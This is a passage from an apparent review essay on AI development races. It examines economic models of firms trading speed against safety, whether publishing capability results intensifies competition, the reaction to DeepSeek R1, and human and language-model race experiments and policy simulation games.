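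So little trust is enough in this example because racing is close to suicidal. With a hazard of 0.51, barely above the gain from going on, the required probability rises to about 18%. Firms therefore need more trust when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme. A rational rival can also cause this problem if it sincerely believes the danger is small. It will behave just like a company that never stops, and others cannot easily tell how it would act if it changed its mind.

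### Gan's estimate of what a common rule would gain

Gan estimates, for one scenario, how much safer today's industry would be under a common rule, which Fudenberg and Koh do not. The companies in Gan's model choose only once what share of computing power goes to capability research, so they cannot respond to each other's behaviour. The model plays out over the "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

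Each company's computing power doubles every six months. Safety research gets 5% of it, capability research gets a share, and the rest serves customers. A year's accumulation of safety knowledge cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Some of the hazard comes from each month a model is in use, and some from each step in training a more capable one. A company that slows down therefore reaches each level better prepared but spends longer there.

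| Case | Computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

The first row contains inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50%. Gan then fitted the weight of the contest, meaning how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize, so that companies in the model would choose 50%. The model's results are in the other rows, which show what would follow if the first row were true.

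They also depend on how fast safety knowledge lowers the risk. Gan set this speed so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, figures that also come from the AI Futures Project. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

The common rule in the table is very severe. With 0.06% of computing power, capability research nearly stops for years, and the takeoff ends within 69 months only because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time. Most of the benefit comes from this long wait. If the rule can delay the takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

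More safety work achieves less without a limit on speed. If every company has to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, racing companies raise capability research to 75% by taking computing power away from serving customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A common rule on speed with the same safety share lowers it to 4.1%.

### Why racing companies refuse to wait

Gan explains the difference by comparing how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff. An industry under a common rule accepts another month if it lowers this total by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly cost of receiving profits later. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points, about 33 times as much.

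The hazard externality raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75 points, because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 points. With the fitted weight, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Under a common rule, no company gains a head start by speeding up, so this reason to hurry disappears.

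The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the reward for arriving first and keeps the hazard externality, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for 39% of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a company counts only a third of the danger, so each benefit from speed, including a better chance of winning, weighs three times as much in its decision.

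The contest matters less when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap, averaged over the two orders, rather than 65%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the hazard externality and the losses from delay alone would push companies past the assumed 50%, so no weight for the contest fits. Companies might therefore go faster than they would under a common rule even without a prize for coming first.

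### One company's restraint

If one of the three companies adopts the common-rule share of 0.06% and the other two remain free to choose, those two reduce their own share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. With a milder limit of 10%, one company's restraint lowers the chance to 68%, while a common rule at the same level lowers it to 52%.

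Most of the shortfall is arithmetic, because each company produces a third of the cumulative hazard. If one almost stops and the others carry on as before, two thirds of the hazard remains, and the chance of catastrophe is still about 61%. The rivals' own slowdown lowers it further, to 57%. Their slowdown is less certain than the arithmetic, because with a somewhat smaller prize, they would speed up if one company slowed down slightly.

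In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three companies to follow the common rule would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can hold without outside enforcement. The results differ mainly because Gan's companies choose once and cannot retaliate, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to a rival that speeds up by racing too. At intermediate hazards, the threat of that response deters both from speeding up. Retaliation would probably work less well among several companies with imperfect information than between two that see everything.

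### The argument that speed reduces danger

Slowing down is safer only if the slower path carries less total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that much of the literature treats halting technological growth as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, each further year with it adds risk, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

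The argument is easiest to see for a state risk, which depends on the technology a society has and recurs for as long as it stays at that level. Suppose a stage of development carries a hazard of 2% a year and lasts ten years. The chance of catastrophe during the stage is about 18%. If society moves through it twice as fast, the chance is about 10%, because there are only five years in which something can go wrong. In general, the cumulative hazard is the sum over all levels of technology of

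(hazard per year at that level) × (years spent at that level),

and doubling the speed halves the second factor everywhere. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety, so faster growth can bring forward a time when risk is low. The benefit belongs to the long run. As Goff (2025) notes in a discussion of the paper, acceleration may raise the danger in the short term even while it lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

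The argument does not carry over to a transition risk, which comes from inventing a technology and disappears once the technology is established. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total unchanged. If doing them in a hurry makes them more dangerous, the total can rise. A passage from the paper that *Strategy* (2026), a commentary, reproduces makes this condition precise: faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard per year rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the time, the total doubles. With both kinds of risk, and speed *v*, the total might then be

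*a*/*v* + *bv*,

where *a* measures the state risk and *b* the transition risk. The safest speed is √(*a*/*b*). It is never zero as long as there is any state risk, but it is low if most of the danger comes from hurried development.

Which kind of risk dominates is open to dispute. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the argument, asked what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. Under the model's assumptions, the hazard would stay constant and the cumulative chance of extinction would keep rising. The commenter expected the hazard to fall close to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. That seems plausible for accidents in development, but less so for nuclear weapons, which remain dangerous even if nobody improves them.

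Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together, including those that protect people. An AI race does not fit this assumption if companies speed up capabilities by taking resources from safety work, or if faster progress in capabilities does not speed up safety research. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at its own pace, an assumption that favours slowing down. But if researchers can learn how to control advanced models only by building and studying them, a slowdown in capabilities would also slow progress on safety.

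In Gan's model, one more month of delay at the racing speed adds 2.6 percentage points to the cumulative hazard through longer exposure and removes 10.8 points through greater safety knowledge, so waiting is well worth it for the industry. If the takeoff lasts nine months instead of 18 and the total danger is the same, the extra month adds 6.4 points and removes 11.0. The case for delay is therefore weaker in a faster takeoff with the same total danger, and it disappears if researchers learn nothing about safety from the passage of time alone.

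## Whether publishing capability results intensifies a race

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model can hold each other to a slow pace because each sees immediately when the other speeds up, which is an argument for publishing capability results. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their one-shot race, in which the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Each team decides only once how much safety to give up, after learning how strong its rival is, so it cannot respond to what the rival does next.

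The effect also depends on whether developers publish a capability score, the method behind it, evidence of safety work, or evidence that they have paused. None of the models covers all of these.

### Capability scores and the gap between rivals

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the one-shot race to two states building a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. It compares races in which neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public.

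Suppose the state with the higher score always wins, enmity is at its maximum, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, which is also its average lead over a weaker rival. When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its actual lead.

A leader with a capability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival therefore chooses a safety level of 0.45, and the chance of disaster is 55%. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.2, it can raise its safety level to 0.7, and the chance falls to 30%. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.8, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%. Disclosure therefore lowers the risk when it reveals a large gap between rivals, but raises it when the gap is small.

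For a leader with capability *x* and enmity *e*, the safety level is *x*/(1 + *e*) when capabilities are private and its lead over the rival divided by *e* when they are public. Both levels are capped at 1. Disclosure makes the leader more careful if the rival's capability is below *x*/(1 + *e*). The table applies these formulas to every pair of capabilities that could arise by chance.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
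|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

Disclosure leaves the average chance of disaster unchanged in the top row, lowers it in the second, and more than triples it in the last two. With a maximum capability of 5, differences in skill are large compared with how much precautions slow a state down. At full enmity, a race with private capabilities is dangerous only if both states are below 2, which happens in 16% of races. A race with public capabilities is dangerous whenever the two states are within 1 of each other, however strong they are, which happens in 36%. So even under the original assumptions, the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities adds danger depends on how much skill matters.

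States are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A small cut in safety changes who wins only if capabilities are nearly equal, and no state can then tell whether they are. AI developers can't be this uninformed, because they test their own models.

### How decisive the race is

In these examples, even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption with a decisiveness parameter, *m*. If one state leads by *d*, its odds of winning are exp(*md*) to 1. A lead of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 when *m* is 5 and 7.4 to 1 when *m* is 20. The race of Armstrong and colleagues is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

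Lower decisiveness helps most when rivals know they are evenly matched. At full enmity, two equal states each choose a safety level of 2/*m*. They take no precautions when *m* is infinite, choose 0.1 when *m* is 20 and 0.4 when it is 5, and take every precaution once it falls to 2. They are more careful at lower *m* because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. For the leader above whose rival is at 0.8, lowering *m* from infinity to 5 reduces the chance of disaster from 90% to 59%. When the rival is at 0.2, the same change raises it from 30% to 37%, because the weaker and less careful state sometimes wins.

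Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public capabilities are safer than private ones except in highly decisive races. In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, private capabilities become safer when decisiveness, *m*, is 6. At that value, a state that dropped every precaution would be about 400 times as likely to win as an equally capable rival that kept them all. An AI race would be that decisive only if safety work slowed developers a great deal.

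There is reason to doubt this switch, however, because the 2023 manuscript's formula for private capabilities makes secrecy look more dangerous than it is. If both states are certain to have almost the same capability, it makes no difference whether capabilities are private or public, and at full enmity they should choose a safety level of 2/*m* either way. The formula gives about 1.4/*m* for private capabilities. Solving the private race directly, with full enmity, a maximum capability of 1 and *m* at 5, gives about a 47% chance of disaster, compared with 52% when capabilities are public. Disclosure is therefore worse in a case where the manuscript's formula makes it look better. The claim that disclosure is safer on average in less decisive races depends on this formula, but the different effects on close and distant rivals don't.

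Published results may also change how decisive developers believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty narrowed, secrecy and spending grew, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output. AI scores that rise steadily with computing power could have a similar effect, because developers can use them to judge how reliably more effort will turn into capability and where their rivals stand. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add to the danger.

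### What earlier technology races suggest

Emery-Xu and colleagues look for these effects in cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that public information might have prevented the race.

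The dates fit that explanation poorly. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000 missiles, so nearly all of the build-up came after it had learned the truth. Orders already placed may account for some of this, but accurate information did not stop the race. The case better supports the narrower point that an unchecked boast can make a rival look closer or stronger than it is. AI developers choose which of their scores to announce, so an independent test could make a race less intense if it replaced an exaggerated claim with a lower figure.

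The launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 is an example of disclosure between close rivals. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the launch, and the United States put its own satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and no rival began a weapons programme in response. Secrecy may explain that, but South Africa may also have had no rival close enough to race. Sputnik is the more persuasive case because the American government changed its priorities soon after a specific public event. But the launch also proved that a satellite would work and humiliated the United States, so the American government was not reacting only to the news that it was behind.

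Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. His remark shows how secrecy can sustain a race against a rival that is barely competing. Yet the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a history that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

### Progress that developers keep hidden

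Rivals can usually buy access to a released model and test it themselves, so withholding its score would hide little from them. Publication matters more for models that a developer is still using only internally.

Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model to such hidden progress. A new capability stays secret for a fixed lag, *L*, until the firm deploys it, and it affects profits and danger only after deployment. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race undetected for that long. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress, and it can keep that lead even if the rival then races too.

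With the values used earlier for the pacing cutoffs (*g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3), a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.2 a year, pacing is worth 5 per unit of current profit. Racing in secret is worth

6.67 − 3.33 exp(−0.15*L*),

which is 3.33 if the rival can respond at once and rises with the lag. It overtakes the value of pacing at a lag of about 4.6 years. The longest lag at which pacing holds falls to 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15 and to four months at a hazard of 0.11. Below 0.1 the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, and at 0.25 or above they can sustain it at every lag. On these invented values, keeping a model internal for several months would undermine pacing only if the danger were barely high enough to support it in the first place.

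Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows a developer's internal research, could shorten the lag. The lag would shorten only if rivals, and not just the developer, learned what the evaluator found. In this model, rivals need to know only whether a firm has exceeded the agreed pace, so the evaluator might report that and keep the scores confidential. That would preserve the threat of retaliation while telling rivals less about how close they are.

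### Evidence that a rival has stopped

A developer that pauses wants its rivals to know, because otherwise they have no reason to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* examines what happens when rivals are slow to learn of a pause. The rival pulls ahead of the firm that stopped, and both remain in danger until the rival learns of the pause and stops too. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so the race can continue indefinitely.

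In the earlier example of trust between firms, with time in years, a hazard of 1 and a gain of 0.5 from going on, endless racing is self-enforcing only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other firm. That is much longer than a developer could plausibly hide a pause, let alone one it wanted to announce. Even with such a delay, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for racing between firms that face this much danger and trust each other to be rational.

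The speed of news matters more when the firms don't trust each other to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and would stop, and otherwise expects it to race forever. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, the firms can still coordinate by both stopping at a date they expect in advance, because racing past that date to check whether the rival has stopped would be too dangerous. If news takes between about seven and 28 months, checking is less dangerous, so each firm prefers to wait for confirmation. The plan to stop together then fails, and endless racing is the only equilibrium. If news takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

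Better monitoring therefore does harm before it does good, but only within a narrow range of trust. In this example, each firm must put the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, firms can switch to stopping first before the joint plan fails, while firms below it have no joint plan to lose.

### Publishing methods and safety work

Publishing a score shows rivals how far ahead a developer is, while publishing the method can help them catch up. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every company publishes all its capability findings at once. Further research by any company then gives all of them the same new capability on the same day, so none can gain a head start.

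A shared frontier removes both the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. When three companies have separate frontiers, each counts only a third of the danger but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. When they share a frontier, a company's extra research brings the arrival date forward by only a third as much, while the danger it counts stays the same. The company then counts a third of both the benefit and the danger, so the two are weighed as they would be under a common rule. In Gan's scenario, sharing the frontier lowers average capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. Removing the contest while keeping the frontiers separate lowers it only to 0.33%.

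Gan lists several ways in which real releases fall short. A late release gives its developer a head start. With the fitted weight on the contest, a six-month lead multiplies a company's odds of beating an equal rival by about 1.6. Research that companies keep private gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan's hazard covers only loss of control over an AI system, so the calculation ignores the danger that criminals will misuse a powerful published method. A company that published alone would help its rivals without receiving their findings in return, so the result is a poor argument for any one company to release its methods.

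Gan notes that monitoring how much computing power goes to safety makes no capability finding public, and therefore does not end the contest. In the one-shot race model, a state chooses its safety level without seeing its rival's choice, so the model does not test the effect of publishing safety levels either. Evidence of safety work could reassure a rival that it can take precautions of its own without falling behind, but it could also show the rival how small a cut in its precautions would let it overtake.

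Publishing safety methods might at least make everyone's safety research more productive. Gan varies this productivity, though not as a result of publication. If safety research yields 25% more knowledge and companies keep capability research at 50% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But companies respond by raising that share to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

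### Launches and the reaction to DeepSeek R1

Developers routinely use capability scores to advertise new models. When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it published their scores beside those of OpenAI's GPT-4 and said that the largest version had beaten the previous best results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Launches like this show that developers expect customers, investors or recruits to care about rank, but they are not evidence that a rival does less safety work when it falls in rank.

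The Chinese company DeepSeek drew a more visible reaction when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1, described its training method, and let anyone download the model. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases".

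Altman's remark is direct evidence that a rival's launch can affect a developer's plans, or at least what the developer says about them. The effect is harder to see in what OpenAI did next. It released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that the model would come out in about two weeks. An earlier release also does not necessarily mean less testing, since the model may already be ready.

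The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 fits the prediction that disclosure intensifies competition when rivals turn out to be close, because many Americans had thought Chinese developers were further behind. However, DeepSeek published a score, a method and a usable model together, at a low price, and from a country the United States regards as its main competitor. Any of these could have caused the reaction. If DeepSeek had released the model without any scores, other developers would have measured its abilities within days.

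### How to isolate the effect of publication

No study appears to have isolated the effect of publishing capability results on how much safety work rivals do. An evaluator that tests unreleased models could run such a study with the developers' consent. For each set of results, it would randomly choose whether to tell the other developers immediately or after three months. Some announcements would give only a score, and others would add the method or say whether the developer was keeping to an agreed pace.

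The researchers would then need records from the rivals, such as how many weeks their testers had, whether managers moved a release date, and how much computing power went to safety work. Release dates would not be enough, because a developer can hurry without cutting precautions. The researchers would also need to record, before each announcement, how far behind each rival believed it was. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about close and distant rivals, developers should test for less time after learning that the gap is small and for longer after learning that it is large. These effects could cancel out in an average over all announcements.

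Developers might refuse to hand over such records or to let a rival learn about an unreleased model. Leaks would reduce the difference between the groups, and collecting enough cases could take years because there are only a handful of leading developers. Until this evidence exists, the case for publishing an unreleased model's score is strongest where rivals overestimate each other or need to see that an agreement is holding, and weakest where two nearly level developers would mainly learn from the score that a small cut in safety could decide which of them wins.

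## Experiments and simulation games

Researchers study competitive races by putting people into artificial ones and watching what they choose. They do this because they cannot give some AI companies a close rival and others none, then compare how much safety work each does. Some run paid experiments with simple rules. Others run role-play exercises in which players represent companies or governments.

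### A two-player race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to represent a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If only one player chose it, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. If both chose it, each got 2, and if both chose Safe, each got 1. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

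A winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none and kept the small sums from each round.

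If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, they tie and each earns 59 units. A player who switches to Unsafe for one round wins outright and, even in the 90% group, earns about 99 on average. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8. As in the formal models, each player gains by being slightly less careful than the other, and both do badly if neither is careful at all.

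Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, although the screen showed them their own risk in every round. A player who chose Unsafe at that rate and won had a 33% chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a 51% chance in the 90% group.

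Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, after the first results did not match their model, and its members differed from those of the other groups in more than one respect. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people take fewer risks when the danger is greater.

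### Answering a rival's Unsafe choice

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). This would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

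This pattern matters for pacing because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on the threat of such a reply. Researchers also usually find it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Many people in that game copy the other player's last move, so the result may reflect a general habit of answering in kind and have little to do with racing.

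The estimated strength of the habit depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model gives each pair of players its own baseline, and in it the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3 (*p* = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). Separate baselines remove differences between pairs that have nothing to do with copying, but they may also remove some of the influence that two players have on each other. The true effect could therefore lie between the two estimates. Since the analysis was exploratory, someone should repeat it with new players before anyone relies on either estimate.

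### Whether falling behind made players less safe

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for it is thin. In the regression that controls for each player's first-round choice, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe (*p* = 0.048). Without that control, the estimate is slightly smaller and the *p*-value is 0.113. The two estimates are consistent with each other, but a claim in a title should not depend on which regression a reader picks.

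Both estimates also apply only when both players chose Safe in the last round. The regression lets the effect of position vary with what happened in that round, and summing its coefficients gives the following odds for a player who is one step behind, compared with one who is level.

| Previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 1.34 times as high |
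| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 1.08 times as high |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 0.84 times as high |
| Both chose Unsafe | 0.81 times as high |

After a round in which they had chosen Unsafe, players chose it less often if they were behind. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so most decisions came after a round in which at least one of the two players had chosen it. A simpler regression, which estimates a single effect of position for all situations, shows a weak tendency for the player in front to choose Unsafe more often.

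The rules of the game make this result hard to interpret. Both players take the same number of turns, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often so far. The rules therefore guarantee that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average. People who lean towards Unsafe will get ahead and then go on choosing it, which could hide a real tendency for others to take risks when they fall behind. To test for that tendency, an experimenter could give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start of a step or two, so that position no longer depends on the player's own past choices.

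### What the players put at risk

Players in this experiment could harm a rival by winning the prize first, but a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would endanger others in order to win, and it left out the hazard externality in Gan's model. People might be more careful when other people's lives are at risk than when they could lose £2 of their own, or they might be less careful, because they would bear only part of the harm.

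Coming second also protected players from the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that, at a maximum risk of 90%, the best one starts with Safe and then copies the rival. Against an aggressive rival, this strategy finishes half a step behind and so never faces the risk. Losing does not protect a careful developer in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

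The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group playing alone or under a rule that bound both players. Every player had a rival, and the groups differed only in how much risk they faced. Some players might have chosen Unsafe just as often without competition, because it paid more in each round.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play the same game against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

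The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. Its first row comes from a computer simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategies | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
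| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The simulation predicts a collapse in Unsafe choices at 90% that did not happen among people. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the simulation close to the human figures, but only by making successful strategies spread 200 times less strongly and adding more random changes of strategy. They chose those settings because they fit, so the fit adds little support to the theory. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the predicted collapse, choosing Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%.

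GPT-5.4-nano resembled people only on average. The rival's last choice was by far the best of five predictors of a person's next choice, carrying 48% of the predictive weight, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also differed from one another far more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening sequences of play into eleven patterns. People's sequences fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into just three. People's choices were still hard to predict. A program that used all five predictors scored 54% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

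The prompt's wording affected the models much more than anything a rival did. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to their choices.

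Pham and colleagues also ran races with more than two companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time across these group sizes. These results cannot settle the disagreement between Gan and Polborn about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs in each round changed along with the number of companies, and Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

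In these larger races, GPT-5-nano's choices at first seemed to support the title of the human study. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt called for a strong appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that copies that often chose Unsafe had taken the lead by doing so, a problem that also affects the human data.

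It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better. Still, a model can return a valid choice in every round without keeping track of the race, and one trained to avoid harm may prefer an option just because it contains the word "safe".

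In the follow-up, Pham and colleagues repeated the main regression on the human data and got a coefficient of 0.606 for the rival's last choice, against the original 0.607. This confirms the calculation but adds little support for the human findings, because the data come from the same people.

### Intelligence Rising

Role-play exercises lack this kind of measurement but present a richer situation. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as leaders of AI companies and governments, choose what to develop and deploy, and negotiate with each other. Facilitators decide the outcomes. The designers intended the game partly as training for AI developers and policy professionals. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) drew lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024.

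Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity repeatedly proved important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. No team ever delayed deploying a system for the sake of safety, which is the finding most directly relevant to racing.

If the games were independent, 43 in a row without a delay would make it unlikely that the chance of a delay was above about 7% per game. But that estimate applies only to this game, which was designed to make teams compete. The facilitators decided how much an early deployment was worth, how likely it was to go wrong and how visible the warning signs were. Teams that never delayed may have correctly judged that delaying would not benefit them under these rules.

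The evidence also comes from the facilitators' accounts of the games, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators have biases. People who run a game to teach others about the dangers of an AI race are likely to notice and remember races. They may also unintentionally steer players towards one, for example by announcing a rival's breakthrough when the discussion slows down. The repeated problems with agreements are somewhat more informative, because the players had to propose the agreements themselves, although the facilitators still decided whether anyone could cheat.

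A fairer test would vary the penalty for delay, making it small for some groups and large for others. Observers who did not know the study's purpose could record how long each team waited. If teams facing a small penalty still refused to delay, the cause would have to be the players rather than the game's design.

### RAND's exercises

RAND has run a larger series of exercises, called "Day After AGI", in which players advise the US government during an invented crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so sessions averaged about 13 players. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations in total.

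Most of what RAND has published on these sessions concerns other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four exercises about loss of control over AI systems.

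The exercise closest to an interstate race is the one in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times. Players first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support. The players, led by someone acting as national security adviser, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course to the president.

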